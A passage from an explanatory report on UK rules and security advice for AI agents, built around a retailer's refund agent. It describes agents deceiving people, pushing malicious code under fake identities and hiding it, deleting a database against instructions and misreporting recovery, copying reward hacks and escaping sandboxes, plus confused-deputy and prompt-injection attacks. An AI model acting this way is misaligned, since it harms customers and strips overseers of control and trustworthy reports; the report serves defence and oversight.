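| Agent closes an account that holds a large credit balance | Probably, if the customer loses access to the money | Probably |
| Agent closes the account of a sole trader who earns a living on the retailer's marketplace | Yes, in most cases | Very likely |

The £35 refusal seems to have no legal effect, though the point remains open. The argument for a legal effect is that a customer with faulty goods may have a legal right to the money, but the refusal leaves that right intact, and the customer can still enforce it in court. The ICO's examples of legal effects are mostly official acts, such as refusing a visa or imposing a fine, which change a person's position directly.

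The same refusal can also affect two people very differently. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident they can identify who will be significantly affected. The retailer cannot tell from an order record which customers are short of money, and collecting data about their finances would be hard to justify under the data minimisation principle, so it is simpler to give every refused customer the safeguards.

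### When human involvement is meaningful

*Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the 2025 Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In its draft guidance, the ICO expects the reviewer to understand the system, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome. The review must come before the decision takes effect, and designing the system doesn't count as involvement. The organisation should keep a record of the review.

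Spot checks do not provide meaningful human involvement in every decision. If an employee checks one refusal in twenty, the other 95% have no human involvement. Reviewing a case only after the customer complains is not enough either. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose software sets credit limits and whose staff review only the cases that customers challenge. It treats those decisions as lacking meaningful human involvement.

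If the retailer asks one employee to confirm 400 refusals in a seven-hour day, the employee has 63 seconds for each. The ICO sets no minimum time. A minute may be enough to see that the kettle in a photograph is intact, but it is unlikely to be enough to assess a disputed history of claims. If the screen shows only "refusal recommended, probable fraud" and the employee clicks to confirm, the employee has not considered the data behind the decision, and the approval would very probably not count as meaningful human involvement. Article 22A also requires organisations to consider how far a decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The ICO warns that reviewers can find profiling hard to explain or challenge.

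If staff rush the approval of a refusal, the law treats the refusal as solely automated, so a significant refusal needs the Article 22C safeguards. The rushed approval doesn't make the refusal unlawful in itself, but a retailer that believes its staff are making the decisions may not have provided any safeguards.

Employers appear to have made this mistake. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reported that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many of those automating recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. Many organisations that claimed to have human review applied it superficially or inconsistently, according to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*. Thirty employers is a small sample, and recruitment differs from customer service, but customer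 service teams face similar pressure to clear a queue.

The refund agent's existing approval step would not solve the problem. It protects the retailer's money by having staff approve payments above £100, but a refusal involves no payment, so staff never see it. The retailer would have to send refusals for review as well to involve people in those decisions. In May 2026, security agencies considered how well such reviews work in practice.

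### What the safeguards require

Where a decision is both significant and solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person information about it. The person must also be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

The retailer might tell the customer that software refused the claim for the £900 television without human review because the account showed four damage claims in a year. The message would invite the customer to send more evidence or ask an employee to reconsider. A general statement in the privacy notice that the retailer uses AI would not be enough, because the information has to concern the decision about that customer. The retailer should take the reason from its record of the decision, since a model asked afterwards to explain the refusal could give a plausible reason that played no part in it.

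The employee who reconsiders the claim needs the power to pay it. If the customer's objection goes back only to the agent, there has been no human intervention. The objection is also untrusted text, so the retailer has a security reason to keep it away from any model that can issue refunds.

### The ICO's January 2026 report

The ICO published *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI* on 8 January 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *ICO tech futures report*, 2026). In its final chapter, *Next steps*, the ICO describes the report as early thinking and tells readers they "should not read it as ICO guidance". A deployer can use it to see what worries the regulator, but it creates no duties and following it offers no protection from enforcement.

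The ICO's other main concerns include unclear responsibilities when several companies supply parts of an agent, a growing number of automated decisions, and complex data flows that make it harder for people to exercise their rights. It also warns of "cascading hallucinations", in which an agent invents a plausible fact and passes it to other agents or databases. A personal assistant with access to someone's messages, calendar and accounts would also create a risk by gathering a lot of information in one place.

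Employees who experiment with agents may start using personal data in ways that nobody has assessed, and an agent created for one task and then deleted may leave little for a data protection officer to examine. The ICO suggests that organisations may need a separate monitoring system, or even another agent, to read the logs. A monitoring agent built on the same model as the agent it monitors might not be an independent layer of defence.

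*Scenarios for the future of agentic AI* describes four scenarios the ICO developed to plan for the next two to five years. They differ in how capable agents become and how widely people use them.

| | Lower capability | Higher capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low adoption** | "Scarce, simple agents": mostly low-risk uses, with heavy human supervision and a few prominent failures | "Agents in waiting": failures are rare, and most harm comes from misuse of effective agents |
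| **High adoption** | "Just good enough to be everywhere": frequent errors, data breaches and demands for redress | "Ubiquitous agents": harm comes from agents working as intended, and mistakes are hard to spot |

The scenarios require different controls. If agents are common but unreliable, the refund agent will sometimes misread claims or disclose the wrong record, and the retailer will need checks, logs and a quick way to correct mistakes. If agents are common and reliable, a retailer could instruct one to search customers' social media for signs of fraud, and it would do so efficiently. Those customers would depend on purpose limitation, data minimisation and fairness, which restrict what the retailer may ask the agent to do, because lower error rates would not help them.

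### The guidance still to come

In early December 2026, deployers were waiting for the ICO's guidance on automated decisions, its statutory code on AI, and its guidance on agents.

The guidance on automated decisions is the furthest advanced. The ICO (2026) consulted on its draft from 31 March to 29 May. Edwin Coe expected a final version before the end of the year (*AI and recruitment*), but on 13 November the ICO still called its products on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". The ICO is keeping the previous version available until it finalises the draft (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The previous version predates the 2025 Act, so the draft better shows how the ICO reads the current law.

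Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the Information Commissioner to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026) points out that the regulations place no new duties on businesses. Once the code is final, courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases and the ICO will have to consider it in enforcement. A breach of the code will not automatically be a breach of the law, but a deployer that departs from it will need a good explanation. In April, Reed Smith found no timetable for a draft.

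The ICO's guidance on agents is at the earliest stage. The ICO (2026) promised it in May as part of its work for 2026/27, then held a call for evidence from 8 October to 20 November. On the opening day, the ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as quoted in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). The 37-page call sets out the ICO's current reading of the law but is not binding, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026).

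The ICO's requests for evidence suggest what the guidance may cover. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests across six themes, with the most on transparency. The ICO asked about session isolation, which would stop text from one customer's case entering another's. It also asked about logs that record which agent took each action and reveal any later tampering. A retailer could adopt both now, since they would help it meet its existing duties on security and breach reporting.

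Another request concerned how logs can support decisions made in several stages. Suppose one agent summarises a complaint, a second scores it for fraud, and an employee approves the refusal after seeing only the score. The employee makes the final decision, but the score may have determined it. The employee's involvement probably isn't meaningful under the draft tests, although the ICO has yet to explain how it would apply them to a chain of agents.

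## Joint guidance on identity, permissions and approval, May 2026

Deployers waiting for the ICO's guidance on agents could already use detailed advice from security agencies. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026 with the NCSC, the NCSC's counterparts in Canada and New Zealand, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency. The guidance is not binding, but it covers matters that the 2025 code left out, such as agents that give each other instructions. On 15 May the NCSC issued a short summary, which New Business reprinted.

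### Five groups of risk and four stages

The agencies divide the risks into five groups. The right-hand column applies each one to the refund agent.

| Risk group | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Too much access, stolen keys, impersonation | Someone copies the agent's key from a shared folder and issues refunds with it |
| Design and configuration | Insecure set-up, unvetted components, poor separation | The agent can still open a delivery firm's system after the contract has ended |
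| Behaviour | Misread instructions, shortcuts, deception, manipulation | The agent takes "close this complaint" to mean "close this account" |
| Structural | Faults that spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a delivery date and another refunds the order as late |
| Accountability | Actions that nobody can trace or explain | Three agents handle a claim, and their logs don't show which one changed the amount |

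One fault can belong to several risk groups. In the agencies' example of structural risk, a small planning flaw makes agents hand the same vague tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some tasks then fail, agents fill the gaps with invented results, and other agents accept those results as true. Finally, an agent picks a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system.

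The agencies sort their advice by stage:

- **Design:** Give each agent its own identity, limit what it can plan, and build in points where a person can interrupt it, approve a step or reverse an action.
- **Development:** Attack the agent in a sandbox, test it with and without other agents present, check outside components, and keep a working version to return to.
- **Deployment:** Work out how someone could misuse the agent, start it with little access, and set it to stop and ask a person when it is uncertain.
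- **Operation:** Monitor the agent's internal steps as well as its outputs, require approval for high-impact actions, and keep checking its permissions.

A retailer that buys a finished agent has little control over the first two stages, but it can turn that advice into questions for the supplier.

### The confused deputy

The agencies use the procurement scenario described earlier as their example of a confused deputy, the kind of flaw that David C sees in language models. The attacker controls only a minor tool that cannot change contracts or approve payments, but uses it to send carefully worded requests to the procurement agent. The agent carries them out with its own authority.

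The payment system confirms that the agent may approve payments, but nothing checks whether the source of the request had that right. Other agents have come to trust the procurement agent's output, so they accept the altered contracts too.

An employee can exploit the same gap. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security updates has broad access to company devices. A malicious insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, destroying records that might have exposed an intrusion.

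One remedy is to allow an action only if both the agent and the person making the request have permission for it. The update agent may have permission to delete logs, but the insider does not, so the software refuses. Similarly, the refund agent can open every order in the database, but customers can claim only on their own orders, so a hidden instruction to refund someone else's television would fail.

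### Identity and permission at each call

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity. The agent's software holds a private key, a long secret number, and a certificate that links the agent to a matching public key. When the software contacts the payment service, it signs a fresh message with the private key. The payment service can verify the signature with the public key without receiving the private key. The agencies advise using mutual transport layer security for these connections, so that the payment service also proves its identity to the agent.

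If five agents share an account, the records can't show which of them paid a refund, and staff can't cut off one without stopping the other four.

The retailer would also keep a registry of approved agents, their keys and their roles. Its systems would refuse any agent or key that was not listed. Staff would regularly compare the registry with the agents running, to find any that an employee had set up for a trial and forgotten.

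Identity only establishes which agent is asking. For permissions, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that a central service decide on each request. If the refund agent asked to return £35 on order 4417, the process might work like this:

1. The payment service verifies the agent's signature and finds its key in the registry.
2. It asks the central policy service whether the agent may make this refund.
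3. The policy service checks that the agent's role includes refunds, that the order belongs to the customer who wrote in, and that £35 is within both the price paid and the agent's limit.
4. If the request passes, the policy service issues a credential that works only for this refund and expires within minutes.
5. The payment service sends the money and records the agent, the customer and the rule that allowed the payment.

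Checking each call lets changes take effect at once. If staff cut the agent's limit from £100 to £20 at noon, the new limit applies to the next refund. But if the policy service fails, refunds stop, assuming the retailer follows the agencies' advice to make systems fail safely.

None of this detects prompt injection. An agent following a fraudster's instructions still has a valid key and passes the first step. The protection comes from the third step, where ordinary software compares the request with the order.

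### Roles, tools and delegation

The agencies suggest dividing work among agents with defined roles, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". At the retailer, the Reader would open customers' emails and extract the order number and the damage claimed. The Orchestrator would choose the next step, and only the Actuator could issue refunds. This resembles the dual LLM pattern and has the same weakness. If the Reader can send the Actuator free text, that text can contain a hidden instruction, as it did in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. The separation is much stronger if the Actuator accepts only an order number and an amount.

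Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. When one agent passes a permission to another, the agencies want the permission to have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. For example, the Orchestrator might allow the Actuator to refund up to £35 on order 4417 within the next ten minutes. Without an expiry time, a permission granted for one complaint could still be available to an attacker months later.

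Each agent should also choose only from an approved list of tools and versions. Attackers can publish a malicious tool under a name close to that of a real one. The list should include versions because an update can change what an approved tool does. Tool descriptions are another risk because the model uses them to choose between tools and picks those with persuasive descriptions more often. A supplier could gain business, or an attacker gain access, by calling a tool "the most reliable way to check any order". The agencies recommend a standard format for descriptions, without persuasive language.

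### Widening autonomy in stages

The agencies advise organisations to start an agent with limited access and expand its autonomy as evidence accumulates. For the refund agent, the stages might be:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare refunds | Check and issue each one |
| 2 | Refund up to £20 to the original card | Approve larger refunds and audit a sample of the rest |
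| 3 | Refund up to £100 to the original card | The same, with a higher threshold |

The retailer should decide in advance what would justify each step. If the agent handles 300 typical claims without a mistake, its true error rate could still be about 1%, or four mistakes a day if it handles 400 refunds daily. A pilot without mistakes also provides little evidence of how well the agent resists attacks, since fraudsters may not have noticed it yet. The retailer would need to run its own attacks on the agent before raising the limit.

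Autonomy should also be easy to reduce. The agencies recommend using continuous evaluation to decide when to withdraw access after failures. Switching to a new model is another good reason to go back a stage, because the earlier results came from a different system.

### Where to place human approval

The agencies say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. If the refund agent could decide which refunds were routine, hidden text in an email could cause it to treat a £900 refund as routine. The payment software should apply the threshold instead.

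The agencies recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and how easily someone can reverse them. They suggest requiring approval for system resets, connections out of the network and deletion of critical records, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. By the same reasoning, a £35 refund to the original card can probably go ahead without approval, but a person should approve a £900 refund. Exporting customers' addresses is not part of the agent's work, so the retailer should block it rather than ask a busy supervisor to judge it.

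Requiring approval only for some requests also keeps the workload manageable. If the agent sends a supervisor 400 requests a day, reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes 3 hours 20 minutes. A more careful two minutes each would take 13 hours 20 minutes, longer than a working day. If only 40 requests exceeded the threshold, careful review would take 1 hour 20 minutes, but spending limits and audits would have to control losses on the other 360.

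### How well people review agents' requests

Two problems weaken approval in practice. People tend to stop examining requests after seeing too many (approval fatigue) and to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it properly (automation bias).

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so these rates aren't proof that users were careless.

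A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 30 seconds per request, the retailer's supervisor would reach the fiftieth request after 25 minutes.

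The testers worked in an artificial environment where their own projects were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with automated checks, which gave it a reason to emphasise the weakness of human review. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

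In the same data, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may be easier to assess because they show where the work is heading, but they may also give users more to disagree with, such as a design they dislike. The gap therefore doesn't show that reviewing plans catches more dangerous actions.

Some bad approvals have causes other than fatigue. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

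People who approved every action individually allowed 40% of the seven actions that went too far. In a second group, a model handled routine actions and passed only ten to the participant, including all seven. That group allowed 46% of the seven, so there was no sign that fewer requests led to better decisions.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140, which left most decisions until later. When those requests arrived, they approved 67% of the excessive actions. Some participants may have decided they wanted the lounge pass after all, which was their choice to make. A retailer's staff, however, spend the retailer's money, so they need written criteria for approval, and firm prohibitions where no exception makes sense.

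Approval requests that give too little information also cause problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents working with files. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of those cases, and the request did not explain the action's effect in 31, with some reports involving both. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

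*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself, so even an accurate description of it may not be enough. Suppose the refund agent changes the card on a customer's account on Monday and requests a £900 refund to "the card on file" on Tuesday. Tuesday's request looks normal unless the supervisor can also see Monday's change.

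Attackers could exploit both problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. A fraudster might send the retailer hundreds of small, genuine-looking claims before the one they most want approved.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks, choosing people with the expertise to judge the output, and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits when the output goes through. For instance, the retailer should not pay its supervisor a bonus for clearing the refund queue. It could also copy Anthropic's test by occasionally adding fake fraudulent refunds, which the payment software would never pay, and measuring how many the supervisor catches. If the supervisor misses too many, the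 approval is a weak layer of defence and may not count in law as meaningful human involvement.

Many experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. This approach suits coding better than issuing refunds, because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit, while a refund may leave the account before anyone reacts.

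### Agents that check other agents

Since people can't review everything, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest asking several agents to approve moderate-stakes actions. For high-stakes actions, they recommend that the agents agree and that a person approve. They also suggest that a second agent check new tasks against policy before the first agent starts them.

The benefit depends on the checkers making independent mistakes. Suppose three agents vote on each refund, and each wrongly approves 10% of fraudulent claims. If their errors are independent, at least two of them will approve 2.8% of fraudulent claims (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If the second and third agents see the first one's answer and copy it, the rate stays at 10%, although the record shows three approvals. The agencies warn that a compromised agent can exploit trust and consensus between agents.

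Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how readily agents copy each other's misconduct. Vaid ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, with the predictions and analysis fixed in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. Agents were instructed not to bypass tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

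Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The label came from an automatic check that accepted any program passing the visible tests, and its approval of one cheat encouraged other agents to cheat.

Vaid also added a reviewer agent built on the same model as the workers. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which supports the agencies' advice. But the cheats stayed in the shared record, almost all marked "rejected", and 59 of the 172 workers that then saw them also cheated. Some might have done so anyway, because in other experiments with that model, between 0% and 44% cheated with no cheat in view, depending on the set-up. A more direct comparison changed only the record, by adding a line that said an audit had reversed the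 acceptance. With that line, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%.

An honest agent's warning to its team about the faulty test helped if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already accepted it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. All 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule on the next problem.

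A similar pattern could develop at the retailer. One refund agent might discover that recording a claim as "lost in transit" avoids the request for a photograph. The payment service would pay the claim, and the shared log would show it as "paid". Other agents that consult the log for examples might then start recording broken kettles as lost parcels. A reviewer agent might spot each false entry, but other agents may still copy any that remain in the log.

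The experiments do not show how often this happens in working systems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and one OpenAI model accounted for about 80% of the agents. Results also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so how models rank may depend on the task.

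A reviewer agent is still useful if its rejection stops the payment. The retailer should have each reviewer decide without seeing the others' answers, and mark work as accepted only after checks that the agents cannot see in advance, as Vaid suggests for code. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record seems sensible too, although Vaid leaves open whether that would stop the spread.

### Should agents do only low-risk work?

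The agencies advise keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but many deployers already use them for more than that. The agencies note at the start of the guidance that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls made through its service for developers and found agents retrieving patients' medical records and trading cryptocurrency, though some of these may have been simulations. Claude classified the actions, judging 0.8% of them (about 8,000) irreversible and finding that 73% appeared to have some human involvement. The data is not specific to the UK. Anthropic counts sending an email to a customer as irreversible, so the refund agent takes an irreversible action every time it replies.

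The main argument for the restriction is that nobody can yet measure an agent's reliability well. According to the agencies, test results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. Agents may also behave differently during testing. A deployer that can't estimate how often an agent will fail has good reason to use it only where failure would do little harm.

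In its summary, the NCSC also says an organisation should ask whether it needs AI at all, or could simplify or remove the process instead. A web form with a box for the order number and a menu of faults could handle many of the retailer's claims with no language model to attack.

But the agencies don't define a low-risk task precisely, and the risk depends heavily on the controls. An agent that can refund at most £35, and only to the original card, is safer than the same agent with no limit. A strict reading of the guidance would exclude both because they read personal data. That would rule out much of customer service, however carefully the agent is restricted.

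The NCSC also sees a place for agents in more sensitive work, such as cyber security. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can do much to realise agents' potential there. An agent that disconnects infected computers could stop an attack sooner than a person could, so waiting for a person carries a risk. But the agent would need powerful access and could shut down a hospital ward's computers by mistake.

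The restriction is most convincing where a failure could cause large, irreversible losses, and less so where ordinary software caps the loss. Software can cap refunds, but it can't as easily limit the harm from leaked addresses. Retailers that go beyond what the advice allows should still be able to name who owns the agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. The NCSC wants organisations to assign these responsibilities before they connect an agent to real systems, and to give those people the power and the incentive to intervene.

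## Agent incidents and the NCSC's advice on containment, summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) went beyond their task and targeted people outside the test. AISI studies the risks of advanced models for the government, so it knows more about agents than almost any deployer. But staff did not discover the behaviour until 28 July, three days after it began. In August the NCSC published advice on containing agents, covering the layers of defence a deployer needs when an agent does something nobody intended.

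### The July test

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent tries to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access to download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. Both were common practice in tests meant to measure the most a model can do.

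Agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

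Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, and AISI had not told it to avoid deception because that seemed unnecessary for models with safety training. The agent was trying to complete its task, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made it appear that no permitted solution existed. The mistake only partly explains the behaviour, because agents also went beyond what was permitted in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

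A deployer could create similar pressure by accident. Suppose the retailer tells its refund agent to close every complaint within an hour, but the payment software blocks refunds above £50. The agent cannot honestly close a complaint about a broken £900 television in that time, so it might falsely tell the customer that the warranty has expired.

### What limited the damage

AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. The sandbox therefore worked as AISI had configured it, but that configuration gave the agents access to the whole internet.

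AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Such monitoring might have detected or blocked the behaviour days earlier.

AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow because it depended on alert people, and no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants, took this to mean that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable, but AISI's point was closer to the opposite.

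AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and rebuilt its controls with help from the NCSC. It resumed most testing about two months later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It also searched its records for similar behaviour it might have missed, scanning about 40,000 past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

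### The October investigations

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations into why the model had behaved this way. AISI's paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

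Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning could make agents harder to monitor. If the refund agent wrote "this is a test order" before paying a fraudulent claim, a monitor that relied on the agent's explanation might let the payment through. Checking the payment record as well would show that real money was leaving the account.

*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the model's conduct severe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests in July but was no longer standard when the assessment was written.

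XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved the models, or they may have been better at recognising a test. This matters to deployers because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could get excellent test results and still misbehave in real use. A payment cap limits the loss whichever explanation is right.

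### What a test with safeguards off can show

Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs. This figure does not estimate how often a deployed agent would overstep, because AISI had removed one layer of defence and left the network open. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

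The test shows that a current model can deceive people in pursuit of an ordinary goal without anyone asking it to. Switching the cyber classifiers back on would not fully solve that problem for the retailer, because they are meant to detect hacking, and an agent that lies to a customer about a warranty isn't hacking.

The test conditions were also closer to some real uses than they might seem. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive security work, and iTnews reported that it ships without the classifiers built into the generally available Fable 5. AISI (2026) argues that failures of this kind matter beyond testing because people increasingly give models long tasks to do unsupervised. The July results are best used to decide which actions an agent's environment should make impossible, and are little help in predicting how often an agent will attempt them.

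### Other incidents

Claude models also gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems in four tests built by one of Anthropic's partners. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured network gave them access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) reports that in another test, OpenAI's agents broke through their restrictions and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI.

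The network at AISI was open by choice, a problem a deployer can address by blocking connections unless a task needs them. In the Anthropic tests the network was open by mistake, which a deployer can guard against by checking that the block works. OpenAI's agents got past restrictions that were in place, and a deployer can respond to that risk by putting another barrier behind the block.

Agents have also gone wrong in commercial use. In July 2025 the American entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company moved to separate customers' development databases from their live ones, which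 protects live data even when an agent ignores an instruction.

An earlier British case involved a chatbot with far less power. In January 2024 the parcel company DPD switched off the AI part of its customer service chat after an update led it to swear at a customer and criticise the company. The incident mainly embarrassed DPD, but a similar fault in an agent that issues refunds could have cost money before anyone noticed.

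### The NCSC's August advice

The NCSC called for stronger safeguards and continuous oversight on 4 August, the day AISI disclosed its incident, UK Defence Journal reported. It published practical advice on 20 August in *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*. Formal guidance will eventually replace this interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The formal guidance does not appear to have come out by early December.

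The NCSC's advice is mainly for organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, they should first decide how much autonomy the job needs. The NCSC classifies levels of autonomy by whether people are in the loop (approving actions first), on the loop (watching) or out of the loop. For higher-risk uses, it recommends combining human oversight with technically enforced controls, and naming people who are responsible for what the agent does.

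One agent can work under all three arrangements. The retailer might keep a person in the loop for refunds above £50, on the loop for smaller refunds, and out of the loop when the agent only tells customers whether a returned parcel has arrived.

The organisation should then write down what the agent may and may not do, including red lines it must never cross, and work out how it could cross them, directly or indirectly. For instance, the refund agent might have no access to the payroll system, but the order database might run on the same server.

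The NCSC warns against relying on a model's built-in safeguards, because attackers can bypass them. If a failure would do more harm than an organisation can accept, the NCSC advises it to add its own controls, such as classifiers or "deterministic provers". A prover is software that checks a proposed action or plan against formal rules, much as CaMeLoT checks a plan before any tool runs.

Prompts should tell the agent what to achieve and when to stop and ask a person, but the NCSC says "do not rely on prompting alone". One reason is that instructions can disappear during a long job. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent's software may compress the older parts into a summary. If the summary leaves out "never refund gift cards", the model no longer has the rule. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions, though a rule built into the payment software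 would still apply without being repeated to the model.

### Sandboxes and network access

The NCSC says agents should always run in sandboxes. It also recommends a default-deny network where possible. Such a network blocks every connection except those on an approved list, or allowlist. Blocking only a list of forbidden sites fails as soon as an attacker registers a new site.

*NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) lists the four levels on the NCSC's scale of network restrictions. The right-hand column applies them to the refund agent.

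| Level | What the agent can reach | Effect on the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | It could send order histories to any website |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations | It can use the model and the order, payment and email services |
| 3 | Only the AI model's own service | It can propose refunds, but other software must bring it the claims and make the payments |
| 4 | Nothing outside; the model runs inside the sandbox | As at level 3, and no customer's email goes to an AI company |

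Level 2 suits an agent that issues refunds itself. Level 3 is safer but needs more software around the agent.

Heaton points out that the approved list at level 2 helps stop even a read-only agent from leaking data through the web addresses it visits. Data can still leave through a connection on the list, such as the refund agent's email service.

AISI's incident shows the same weakness. The software project was on GitHub, which many coding agents need for downloading code, so a typical allowlist would have included it and allowed the malicious submission as well as the downloads. The NCSC suggests using a proxy for cases like this, a program that inspects each request between the agent and the network. A proxy that can tell the service's different types of request apart could allow downloads but hold anything the agent tries to publish until a person approves it.

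A second scale covers compute isolation, or how separate an agent's computing is from other work. It ranges from sharing a machine with no separation to having dedicated hardware. Common arrangements in between include containers, which separate programs but share the core of one operating system, and virtual machines, which each run their own operating system. If the refund agent shares a server with the payroll system, a flaw in that server could give an attacker access to staff salaries.

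The NCSC also warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in their own sandboxes, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of the settings. One simple check is to try to open an unapproved website from inside the sandbox. The retailer could run this check automatically every hour and after each network change, which would reveal a mistaken connection like the one in Anthropic's tests.

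### Keeping keys away from the agent

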